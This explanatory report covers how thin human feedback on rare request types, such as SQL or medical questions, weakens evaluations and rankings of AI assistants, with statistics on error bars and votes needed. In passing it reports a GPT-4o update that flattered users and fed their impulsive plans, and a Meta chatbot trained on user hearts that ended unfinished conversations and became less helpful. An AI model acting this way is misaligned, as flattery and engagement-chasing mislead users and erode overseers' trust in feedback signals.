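# How thin human feedback on rare request types affects evaluation of deployed AI models

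## What are request types, and how do people judge the answers?

Companies that run AI assistants, and customers who choose between them, evaluate the models partly by asking people to judge the models' answers. Users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, visitors to public websites vote for the better of two answers, and paid raters and experts grade answers one at a time. Most of these judgements concern common requests. An evaluator may have almost no judgements for a rare request, even when the model's overall score is based on a million of them.

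One type of request is to write a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving records from a database. Programmers often ask models for this, but SQL queries make up only 0.6% of requests on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models (later renamed LMArena, and Arena since January 2026). In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate that a stable ranking of models on SQL alone takes 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes. At 0.6%, the site would need between 500,000 and 830,000 votes of all kinds, which they round up to about a million, and collecting that many takes months. A ranking for one particular SQL task, such as joining two tables, would take longer still. A developer looking for the best SQL model can use the overall ranking right away, but SQL votes have had very little influence on it.

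### Request types

A request type is a group of user requests that an evaluator treats as one kind, such as "editing an email" or "checking a drug interaction". Its traffic share is the fraction of all requests to the deployed model that belong to it. The long tail consists of the many request types that each have a small traffic share.

The evaluator decides where one request type ends and the next begins, and a type's rarity depends on that decision. "Programming" is common, but "writing SQL" is a rare type within it, and "joining SQL tables" is rarer. An evaluator who kept dividing would end up with a separate type for every request. Calling a type rare therefore means little without saying how finely the requests were divided.

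Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, divided the requests behind 135,634 LMArena votes on 53 models into types. A language model wrote a short topic description for each request, and a clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into 400 groups by meaning. A stronger language model then proposed broader headings. The researchers corrected these by hand, adding 10% of the headings and moving 13% of the groups, and ended up with 8 top-level and 53 mid-level categories.

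Finer groups describe a request better but contain fewer votes. Each vote compares two models, so an even spread would give each model about 640 comparisons in each of the 8 top-level categories, 97 in each of the 53 mid-level ones and 13 in each of the 400 groups. The real spread is far from even. Jung and colleagues tried between 100 and 600 groups. As the number of groups rose, the probability that two models' scores overlap, making the models hard to tell apart, grew almost in proportion. Jung and colleagues chose 400 as a compromise, but an evaluator with other needs could reasonably choose a different number.

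### Who judges, and what the judgement measures

A human judgement, called a label in statistics papers, is one person's rating, vote or grade of one answer or a pair of answers. In this report, human feedback means all the human judgements together, whoever supplied them.

Users' **thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks** are the easiest judgements to collect. These users had a real need and have just read the answer, so a click measures their satisfaction at that moment. Few users click, and those who do are self-selected. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), developers clicked a thumb on about 0.6% of turns with a coding assistant. Clicks can also miss false answers, because a user who believes one has no reason to click thumbs-down. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's assistant Claude, and 79.8% of the ratings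 were positive. The positive share was higher among interactions that an automatic classifier flagged because the assistant might distort the user's picture of reality, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory.

OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the small group of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it, based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific evaluation for sycophancy, the habit of pleasing users at the expense of good advice. It relied on the user signals and launched the update, then began withdrawing it within days because the model flattered people and encouraged their anger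 and impulsive plans. OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings as an extra training signal for the update, and it concluded that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

A **pairwise vote** is a person's choice of the better of two models' answers to the same request. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Chatbot Arena* that they built their site around comparisons because it is difficult to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading scale, whereas each of them can compare two answers. A visitor types any request, reads replies from two anonymous models side by side, and then presses one of four buttons to choose the first model, the second model, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

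The "both are bad" button records an absolute judgement that neither answer is good enough, while a vote for a winner is relative. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tracks 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend. Voters had become harder to satisfy, but they still preferred the same models. An evaluator with few judgements on a rare request type will be tempted to add old ones, but old absolute judgements may reflect a more lenient standard.

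Preference also differs from correctness. Jung and colleagues took 2,143 pairs of answers to mathematical problems with a definite solution, keeping only pairs where two language models agreed on which answers were correct. In 23% of the pairs, exactly one answer was correct, and voters chose it as the winner 74% of the time. Some of their mistakes were on problems with complex formulas or exact calculations, such as taxes and discount rates. Votes are probably least reliable where voters cannot easily check the answer, which is the case for many specialised requests.

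**Paid raters.** Evaluators also hire people to judge answers, often through crowd-work services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The evaluator picks the requests and sets the questions, so it can send raters a rare request on purpose instead of waiting for a user to make one. Rating forms usually ask for more than a single click. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), for instance, participants scored each answer on seven scale questions and could explain their reasons in their own words. These ratings measure how an answer looks to an attentive member of the public, who may know no more about a topic such as drug interactions than the person asking.

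Evaluators need people from the relevant profession to judge answers to professional requests, and their time is expensive. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of models on professional work, experts ranked deliverables without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and two experts agreed 71% of the time.

Other tests break the grade into separate criteria. In *MKA* (2026), three experts marked each deliverable pass or fail on every criterion and explained why. They were nearly unanimous, largely because the criteria were factual checks, such as whether a computed value fell within a tolerance. Medical criteria leave more room for opinion. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that physicians supplied 60,896 grades of 29,511 answers for HealthBench, a test built on health conversations, using 34 criteria that many conversations share. In a Japanese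 version, *JHealthBench-L* (2026), two physicians graded the same 911 items and agreed on 75.6% of them, compared with about 50% expected by chance. A single expert grade is therefore still one professional's opinion, although it measures professional quality more closely than a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down does.

An **automatic judge** is a model that grades answers in place of a person. A reward model, which some papers call a preference model, is an automatic judge trained on human feedback to predict which answers people prefer. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 26 general-purpose models could predict whether users of a Chinese assistant had reacted well or badly to an answer. The best model was right 75.3% of the time, and a reward model that the researchers trained for the task reached 77.2%; guessing would score 50%.

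### From votes to scores

Pass-or-fail grades are easy to summarise: the evaluator counts the failures and divides by the number of answers. Pairwise votes need one more step, because each vote concerns only two models and a ranking may cover a hundred. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns pairwise votes into one score per model. If models A and B have scores s_A and s_B, the chance that B beats A is the logistic function of the difference:

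P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_B − s_A)))

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give B a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. A computer searches for the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Adding the same number to every score changes no prediction, so Chiang and colleagues fix one model's score at zero.

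The formula also predicts results for pairs that voters have rarely compared. Suppose B beats A in 73% of votes and C beats B in 73%. B's score is then 1 point above A's and C's is 1 point above B's, so C leads A by 2 points, and the formula predicts that C will beat A in 88% of votes.

A Bradley–Terry score only compares models with each other, so a model can lead the ranking on a request type where every model's answers are poor. The score is also an average over whatever voters happened to ask. Chiang and colleagues weight the votes so that frequently displayed pairs of models do not dominate the result, but their formula does not correct for how common each request type is. If 0.6% of the votes are on SQL requests, those requests get roughly 0.6% of the weight.

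### The average request and each request type

An evaluation can measure how good a model is on an average request or on each request type, and the results can differ a good deal. None of the eight Claude models in the LMArena data that Jung and colleagues studied is in the overall top 20, but three of them are in the top 5 in the category "Data Processing & Analysis". A company choosing a model to clean up spreadsheets would miss all three if it picked from the top of the overall ranking.

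This example uses an invented assistant with four request types and made-up figures to make the arithmetic easier to follow. An answer fails if a competent person would reject it. The failure rates are the true ones, which a real evaluator would have to estimate.

| Request type | Traffic share | Answers that fail | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email editing | 60% | 5% | 3.00 points |
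| Programming | 35% | 8% | 2.80 points |
| Contract questions | 4.5% | 15% | 0.68 points |
| Medicine questions | 0.5% | 30% | 0.15 points |
| All requests | 100% | 6.6% | |

Each request type's contribution is its share of traffic multiplied by its failure rate, and the four contributions add up to an average failure rate of 6.6%. Email editing and programming account for 5.8 of the 6.6 percentage points. Medicine questions fail six times as often as email edits but add almost nothing to the average because they make up so little of the traffic.

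To estimate the average, the evaluator might draw 1,000 requests at random and have a person judge each answer. About 66 would fail, but the count would vary from sample to sample. The standard error is the typical size of the resulting error in the estimate. For a failure rate p and n judged answers, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.066 × 0.934 / 1,000), or about 0.8 percentage points. Roughly 95% of such samples would give an estimate within two standard errors of the true rate, between about 5.0% and 8.2%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many judgements.

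Now suppose an update makes the assistant worse at medicine, so that 60% of its medical answers fail instead of 30%. The average failure rate rises from 6.6% to 6.8%. That change is about a fifth of one standard error, so an evaluator who watches only the average would almost certainly miss it. Looking at the medicine questions separately would help little with this sample, because there would be only about five among the 1,000 requests.

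## How unevenly do requests and human feedback fall?

Two request types make up 95% of the invented assistant's requests. Traffic on real assistants is also uneven. Human feedback adds to the imbalance because people who vote on answers ask for different things than ordinary users do, and few ordinary users rate answers.

### What users ask for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) studied messages sent on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. The researchers picked one message at random from each of about 1.1 million conversations. They left out people who were under 18, had not logged in or had opted out of sharing their messages for training. Nobody on the team read the messages. Software removed personal details, and a small language model, GPT-5 mini, used up to ten earlier messages as context to put each message into one of 24 categories,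 which the researchers then grouped into seven topics.

Practical guidance, writing and seeking information together account for about 77% of ChatGPT conversations. Tutoring and teaching, a category within practical guidance, makes up 10.2% of messages. Computer programming makes up 4.2%, mathematical calculation 3% and data analysis 0.4%. ChatGPT's consumer users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so even 0.4% is about 10 million messages a day.

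Even 24 categories are too broad to show how common most rare request types are. One category covers health, fitness, beauty and self-care, and the classifier's instructions give a question about doing one's eyebrows as an example. A question about a drug interaction would probably fall there or in the category for specific information, and an evaluator could not tell from either category's share how common such questions are. Published figures can also omit the rarest types. When Chatterji and colleagues sorted the messages by work activity, they withheld the share of any activity with fewer than 100 users.

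The measured share of a rare type is also less certain than that of a common one. Chatterji and colleagues checked their classifier on 149 messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations shared with users' consent. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. On the seven topics, the classifier scored 0.56 against the most common label among three human annotators, who scored 0.47 with one another. This is reasonable support for the shares of the large topics, but if data analysis is as rare in WildChat as on ChatGPT, 149 messages would contain less than one example on average. Small classifier errors also distort the share of a rare type more. If data analysis really makes up 0.4% of messages and the classifier wrongly adds one in every 200 of the others, more than half of the messages in the category would not belong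 there.

Anthropic divides requests much more finely in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Its automated system assigns each sampled conversation to a task from O*NET, a US government-backed database of occupations and the tasks they involve. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) reports more than 3,000 different tasks on Claude.ai, its chat website, in November 2025. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of conversations, up from 21% in January 2025, and one of them, correcting errors in software, made up 6%. The remaining tasks averaged about 0.025% each, or 250 in a million conversations.

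Anthropic (2026) reported in *Learning curves* that the share of the ten most common tasks had fallen to 19% by February 2026. Some coding work had moved from the website to the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on winter break, and personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up. On the API, the ten most common tasks made up 33% of traffic, almost the same as in November. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, splits a coding job into many smaller API calls, which the system labels as separate tasks. The measured concentration therefore depends partly on what counts as one request.

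How often a type of request appears also depends on the date. Each of these editions used a sample from a single week. For a later edition, Anthropic sampled conversations continuously through the spring of 2026 and could track changes by day and hour. Requests about tax were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. An evaluator who collected judgements only in May would have underestimated how common tax questions were when people most needed good answers to them.

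The figures of 77% for ChatGPT and 24% for Claude.ai do not show which service's users are more alike in what they ask for. If all seven ChatGPT topics were equally common, any three would cover 43% of the traffic, so 77% is less than twice the even share. If all 3,000 Claude.ai tasks were equally common, any ten would cover 0.3%, so 24% is about seventy times the even share. Claude's traffic isn't necessarily more concentrated, though, because fine categories reveal unevenness that broad ones average out. The researchers also classified different things. The ChatGPT categories describe what the user wants from a message, including leisure and small talk, whereas Anthropic matched whole conversations to a list of tasks from paid occupations.

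The two products seem to have different users. Computer and mathematical tasks, most of them coding, made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, while programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages. Chatterji and colleagues compared their result with an earlier Anthropic figure and attributed the gap partly to differences in who uses each assistant and partly to Anthropic's focus on occupational tasks. A request type can therefore be rare on one assistant and among the most common on another, so evaluators need the shares for the product they are evaluating.

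### What voters ask for

Jung and colleagues studied votes cast on LMArena, a public comparison site, from April to July 2025. About 30% of the requests concern programming and software development, compared with 4.2% for programming in the ChatGPT study, which covers an overlapping period. They conclude that software developers and people who work on AI are overrepresented among the voters.

Some voters were only trying out the site. More than 1,000 of the requests are just a greeting such as "hi there", and another 205 ask how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", a question users pass around to test models. Two models' replies to a greeting often hardly differ, yet voters picked a winner for 79% of the greetings. Greetings make up at least 0.7% of the votes, slightly more than the 0.6% that Frick and colleagues found for SQL queries in other data from the same site. Largely arbitrary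 votes on greetings therefore carry about as much weight in the overall ranking as all the SQL votes.

The mix of requests would matter little if the same models were best at everything. To test whether they are, Jung and colleagues ranked the models in each of the 53 mid-level categories by the share of votes they won. They left out ties and adjusted the win rates of models with few votes to allow for uncertainty. Then they compared each category's ranking with the overall one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated.

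The overall ranking correlates closely with the category rankings for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage (above 0.93), so someone choosing a model for home-maintenance questions would lose little by using the overall list. The correlation drops to 0.76 for simple queries and quick facts, 0.70 for web front ends, and 0.60 for data processing and analysis, where three Claude models rise into the top five. Web front ends are part of software development, the subject voters ask about most, so a category's ranking can differ from the overall one even within a well-represented subject.

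A single model's rank can vary widely between request types. Minimax-m1 ranks 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 votes and lost 30. Its win rate in mathematics is more than eight standard errors above its win rate elsewhere, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The evidence is weaker for kimi-k2, which falls 16 places on requests about political or historical disputes. Jung and colleagues found 1,158 such requests. Spread evenly, these would give each of the 53 models only about 44 answers, so part of the fall could easily be due to chance.

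These results also depend on how the researchers drew the categories. When they repeated the procedure with different numbers of categories, the runs agreed on 86% of the requests about which fell into the categories that differ most from the overall ranking and which fell into those that differ least. The overall pattern is therefore fairly stable, although the exact correlation for a single category might not be.

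An evaluator who finds few votes on a request type should check whether the type is rare among users or only among voters. Data analysis is rare among ChatGPT's users, at 0.4% of messages. Other types may be common in daily use but rare on a voting site, because people go there to test models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes this difference between two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the same site as the LMArena votes and contains short exchanges with many odd or ill-defined tasks. WildChat comes from a free chatbot that people used for everyday tasks, and its conversations are longer, with more complex instructions.

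The excess of software requests reduces the share of everything else. If software takes 30% of the votes instead of about 4%, all other types together have 70% instead of 96%, so each loses only about a quarter of its share on average. If a type loses more than that, voters must be avoiding it for some other reason, perhaps because it involves private documents or symptoms that people would not paste into a public website.

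The remedies differ as well. Suppose that hardly anyone on a public site asks the models to edit an email, while 60% of the invented assistant's users do. The assistant's owner can close that gap by drawing requests at random from its own logs and paying people to judge the answers, since 1,000 random requests would include about 600 email edits. The same sample would include few medicine questions, because the assistant's users rarely ask them, so the evaluator has to look for them on purpose.

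### How seldom users rate an answer

A company can also ask its own users for ratings, which avoids the skew of a voting site, but users rarely respond. *Reading Between the Lines* is based on nine weeks of logs, from March to May 2025, of a coding assistant that Google's own developers use. The researchers randomly sampled 372 developers who had each made more than ten requests. These developers sent about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations and clicked a thumb on about 200 answers, the 0.6% of turns already mentioned. The clicks fell in about 120 conversations, or 2% of the total, and so came from at most 120 developers. At least two thirds of the sample therefore never clicked a thumb in nine weeks. The researchers attribute this to a lack of motivation, because developers do not want to interrupt their work.

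Meta works with an even sparser signal. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press on an answer to add a heart, which the company calls a love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that about 0.1% of the model's messages receive one. They trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would get a heart, using a million examples selected so that 10% were positive. At a rate of 0.1%, those 100,000 positive examples correspond to about 100 million messages. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in love reactions.

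Han and colleagues then trained the chatbot with this reward model and two others, which scored helpfulness and safety. With the strongest setting, love reactions rose by 28%, mostly in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The chatbot became more cheerful and said goodbye more often, because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and some of these answers ended conversations that the user had not finished. The helpfulness score fell by 16%. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones. A rating that users give mainly for friendly conversation can therefore change how the model answers every type of request, including types that received no hearts.

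Because users rarely click thumbs up or down, researchers have looked for feedback in what users write next. *Reading Between the Lines* used a language model to classify the tone of each developer's follow-up message. The model found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of all turns (about 7% negative and 1% positive), more than 13 times the rate of thumbs ratings. Its labels were correct for 75% of a sample that two people checked by hand.

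Liu and colleagues found much more feedback because they counted more kinds of message as feedback. Besides praise, they included messages in which the user rephrases the request, points out a mistake or asks for something the answer left out. They labelled every user message after the first in 108 conversations. Feedback appeared in the user's second message in 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations and 30 of 34 WildChat conversations. It was even more frequent in later messages, and most of it was negative. When they asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to find feedback automatically, it found only 36% of the feedback that people had labelled, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

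The balance between praise and complaint depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In a sample of ChatGPT thumbs ratings, 86% were thumbs-up. Chatterji and colleagues also used a classifier to label users' follow-up messages, and by July 2025 good reactions outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one. The Google researchers found the opposite among developers. Part of the difference may come from the users and their tasks. But the ChatGPT classifier barely agreed with human annotators (kappa of 0.14), and the annotators barely agreed with one another (0.20). Even after a user had clicked thumbs-down, the classifier labelled the next message good about as often as bad. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that follow-up messages will give them reliable judgements on rare request types.

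### From traffic to judgements

The number of ratings for a request type depends on both imbalances:

ratings = turns × traffic share × feedback rate

Medicine questions make up 0.5% of the invented assistant's traffic. At the 0.6% rating rate from Google's study, a million turns would give 1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.006 = 30 ratings of medicine answers. The table compares all four request types, first at that rate and then at the 0.1% rate of Meta's love reactions, assuming that users rate every type equally often.

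| Request type | Turns per million | Ratings at a 0.6% rate | Ratings at a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email editing | 600,000 | 3,600 | 600 |
| Programming | 350,000 | 2,100 | 350 |
| Contract questions | 45,000 | 270 | 45 |
| Medicine questions | 5,000 | 30 | 5 |
| All requests | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 |

The assistant fails on 30% of medicine questions, so 1,500 of its 5,000 medical answers are bad. If 86% of the 30 ratings are thumbs-up, as on ChatGPT, the assistant's owner receives about four complaints. That is too few to show whether the failures involve dosages, side effects or drug interactions, and the complaints may be spread across several versions of the model.

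Services with more traffic collect more ratings on rare request types. A service with ChatGPT's 2.6 billion messages a day would collect about 79,000 ratings a day on a type with 0.5% of traffic, if its users also rated 0.6% of answers. At the same rates, a company with 10,000 turns a day would wait 100 days for 30 ratings, and it may well have changed the model by then. The shortage is therefore worst for small deployments and finely divided types.

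Even a large experiment can collect too little feedback on rare request types. Han and colleagues tested each version of Meta's chatbot on at least a million user messages. At a rate of one heart per 1,000 messages, the original version would receive about 1,000 hearts and the most strongly trained one about 1,280, a difference far too large to be chance. For a request type that makes up 0.5% of the traffic, the same experiment would produce about five hearts for the original and six for the other, too few to show which version those users liked better.

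### Why some types get less feedback than others

The table's equal feedback rates are a simplification. Meta's love reactions cluster in conversations where users bond with the chatbot, ask for recommendations or want help with personal writing, so the rate must be above the 0.1% average in those uses and below it elsewhere. Han and colleagues do not report a rate for each use.

Conversation length affects how much feedback researchers can collect. A user who gets a quick fact and leaves writes no follow-up message for them to analyse. In the Google study, about a third of conversations had only one user message. Conversations with negative sentiment averaged about ten turns, compared with about four for neutral ones. Evaluations based on follow-up messages therefore give more weight to long, troublesome tasks than to questions that take one answer, even if that answer is wrong.

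Users can also judge some answers more easily than others. A programmer can run the code and see whether it works, often within minutes. Someone who asks about a contract clause or a drug may not learn for months whether the answer was right, and by then is unlikely to go back and rate it. When Chatterji and colleagues had people label users' satisfaction, they withheld the assistant's answers, partly because judging an answer accurately can take a subject expert. The user who asked the question often lacks that expertise too. People probably rate such answers less often, or rate the tone and layout instead, although none of these studies measured this directly.

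For request types where the assistant should often decline or give bad news, approval is a poor measure of quality even when ratings are plentiful. Han and colleagues noticed that users tend not to react positively when the chatbot refuses a request, even if the refusal is appropriate, and that their reward model sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores as a result. In WildChat and LMSYS, Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When they read those requests, they found that users tend to praise a model for going along with an improper request.

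When users rate some request types more often than others, those types count for more than their share of traffic in any average over the ratings. Suppose that users rate 1% of the invented assistant's email edits and 0.2% of its programming answers. Email editing has 1.7 times the traffic of programming, but it would receive more than eight times as many ratings (6,000 per million turns, against 700). The overall share of thumbs-up would then mostly reflect how people feel about email edits. The owner can correct this by calculating the share of thumbs-up for each type and weighting those shares by traffic.

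Users don't complain about false answers they believe, and weighting the feedback cannot correct for those missing complaints. If only users who spot a wrong dosage click thumbs-down, collecting more ratings on medicine questions will not remove the bias.

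## How far can a score be trusted when few people have judged the answers?

Even if users noticed every false answer, a score based on a handful of ratings would still have a large chance error. Suppose the owner of the invented assistant draws 2,000 conversations at random and has a competent person judge one answer in each. The standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), differs greatly between request types.

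| Request type | Judged answers | True failure rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email editing | 1,200 | 5% | 0.6 points |
| Programming | 700 | 8% | 1.0 points |
| Contract questions | 90 | 15% | 3.8 points |
| Medicine questions | 10 | 30% | 14.5 points |
| All requests | 2,000 | 6.6% | 0.56 points |

The owner learns the overall failure rate to within about one percentage point. For medicine, two standard errors are 29 points, so the estimate could fall almost anywhere between 0% and 60%. Ten is also just the expected number of medicine questions, and samples of this size usually contain between 4 and 16.

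Even 2,000 judgements are far too few to detect, from the average, the update that doubles medicine failures to 60%, because it raises the average by only 0.15 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise (a power of 80%), using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the owner would have to judge about 440,000 random answers from each version of the assistant. If the owner judged only medicine answers, about 40 from each version would be enough.

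### Error bars for a handful of answers

The owner does not know the true failure rate, so has to use the observed rate in the formula. The usual 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 3 failures in 10 answers, it runs from 2% to 58%. With 1 failure, it runs from −9% to 29%, although a failure rate cannot be negative. With no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval is just 0%, even though ten good answers do not prove that the assistant never fails.

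This interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which describes how averages behave in large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such intervals on 80,000 simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but the usual interval did so 92.5% of the time with 100 questions and less often with fewer.

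Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which stayed close to 95% coverage even in small samples. The Wilson method takes each possible true rate, calculates the standard error from it, and keeps the rate if the observed result lies within 1.96 standard errors. For 3 failures in 10 answers, it gives 11% to 60%; for 1 failure, 2% to 40%; and for none, 0% to 28%. These intervals are still very wide because ten answers reveal little about the true rate.

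All these formulas assume that the answers are unrelated. Ten medicine questions might all come from one person asking about one drug, and the answers would then tend to pass or fail together. If the correlation between any two results is 0.2, the ten answers carry only as much information as about 3.6 unrelated ones (10 / [1 + 9 × 0.2]). Statisticians have a standard correction for such clusters, but Bowyer and colleagues found that it also gave unreliable intervals in small samples.

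### When no answer fails

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n unrelated answers all pass is (1 − p)^n. At the assistant's true rate of 30%, ten medicine answers would all pass 2.8% of the time. An evaluator who sees no failures can calculate an upper limit for p, usually the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* applies to small medical trials. For ten answers, the limit is 26%.

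For larger samples the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends this approximation, called the rule of three, for samples above 30. At ten answers it gives 30% instead of the exact 26%.

The rule also applies to subgroups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use it to set an upper limit on the rate of an unseen side effect within an age group or one sex. In that case, n is the number of patients in the group. If none of the 2,000 judged answers contains dangerous advice, the evaluator can put the overall rate of dangerous advice below 0.15%, but with only ten medicine answers, the limit for medicine is still 26%. To lower that limit to 1%, the evaluator would need about 300 medicine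 answers, none of them dangerous. Because medical requests make up 0.5% of traffic, a random sample would need 60,000 conversations to include that many.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm. The same question matters here because the rule limits only the rate of failures that judges would notice. If judges catch half of the wrong dosages, the limit on the true rate rises from 3/n to 6/n.

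### How many votes a ranking needs

Ranking models often takes more judgements than estimating a failure rate, because competing models can be very close in quality. Suppose model B would beat model A in 52% of all votes. With 100 votes, the standard error of the observed win rate is about 5 percentage points, more than twice B's 2-point margin above an even split.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for the number of votes needed. If δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, and the test gives false alarms 5% of the time, then

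n ≈ (1.96 + z)² / (4δ²)

where z is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%. Halving the lead quadruples the number of votes.

| True win rate | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 260 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,600 |

These are votes on a single pair of models, not counting ties. If 0.6% of votes concern SQL, a pair would need about 130,000 votes of all kinds to get 780 on SQL. The 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes that Frick and colleagues consider enough for a stable ranking would have to cover every model on the site. Their data included 130 models, so 5,000 votes would give each model about 77 comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model helps by combining direct and indirect comparisons, but a ranking based on so few votes would probably separate strong models from weak ones and leave the order of similar models uncertain.

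Lee examined 34 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 votes that named a winner, to see how close real models are. In the median pair, the better model's win rate was 32 percentage points above 50%, and detecting a lead that large with 90% power would take about 26 votes. In six pairs (17.6%), the lead was 10 points or less, and detecting the median lead among those six would take about 506 votes. Six pairs are too few to show how common close pairs are. Lee also points out that pairs with a clear winner tended to collect more votes, so the sample may underrepresent close pairs.

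Leaving out ties makes the number of votes needed look smaller. Ties made up 21% of the votes in the typical close pair, compared with 11% across all pairs. When Lee counted each tie as half a vote for each side, the number of votes needed for a pair near the close end of the range rose by about 60%.

Lee argues that differences between models are easier to detect with a fixed set of test questions than with visitors' own requests, but the evidence is mixed. In random subsets of 50 judgements, the typical difference between two models was 6.6 standard errors on MT-Bench, which uses fixed questions, and 3.9 on Chatbot Arena. In the full data, however, the median lead was slightly smaller on MT-Bench (28.5 points against 32.1), and the two models were within 10 points of each other in 3 of its 15 pairs, about the same share as on Chatbot Arena.

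Lee suggests collecting 30 to 100 votes as a pilot and using the observed lead to plan the full study. If a model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, the full study would need about 731 votes. But the standard error of that 56% is 7 points, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%. If it is 70%, 66 votes are enough, but if it is very close to 50%, the number needed is impractically large. A pilot of this size can identify a large lead but is a poor guide to how many votes are needed to detect a small one.

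Lee also warns against treating an inconclusive comparison as proof that two models are equally good. With 30 votes on a rare request type, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the better model wins at least 76% of the time. The test will often miss a smaller lead, even one that matters to users.

### How uncertain a model's rank is

A model's rank depends on its comparisons with every other model, so small errors in the scores can move it many places. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) calculate the range of ranks consistent with the data. They test each model against every other one and count how many are clearly better and how many are clearly worse. If 3 of 45 models are clearly better and 30 are clearly worse, the model's rank lies between 4 and 15. Because each model is tested many times, they use Holm's procedure, which sets stricter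 thresholds to keep the chance of any false result for that model below 5%.

They applied the method to 45 models from LMArena with more than 2,000 comparisons each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was alone in first place. OpenAI's o3 was second, but its true rank could be anywhere from 2nd to 7th, and GPT-4.1, which was 12th, could be anywhere from 9th to 20th. Only 19 points separated second place from eighth. If the scores use the site's usual scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, the second-placed model would beat the eighth in about 53% of votes.

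All of these ranks come from votes on every kind of request. The 95% interval for o3's score extends about 6.5 points on either side. With only the 0.6% of votes on SQL, it would extend about 84 points, roughly 13 times as far, and reach down to the score of the model in 24th place.

More judgements per model do not help if the models are nearly equal. Neuhof and Benjamini also ranked 15 models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 100 questions per subject. In high-school macroeconomics the models fell into several distinct groups. In abstract algebra the researchers could not tell any of them apart, although all 15 had answered the same questions and each answer was either right or wrong.

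Many evaluators estimate the uncertainty of a rank by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the existing data and ranking the models again each time. In simulations where some models were truly tied, bootstrap intervals covered the correct ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for Neuhof and Benjamini's method. Ties and near-ties are especially hard to rule out on rare request types, so bootstrap intervals may be too narrow there.

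### False alarms among many request types

Small samples can also make a model look bad at a type of request it handles well. Suppose an evaluator divides traffic into 400 types, as Jung and colleagues did, and collects 20 judgements on each. If the model fails 10% of the time on every type, about 17 types will show at least 5 failures, a rate of 25% or more. The worst will probably show 6 or 7. An evaluator who looked only at the types with the most failures would think the model had serious weaknesses, although it performs equally well on all 400.

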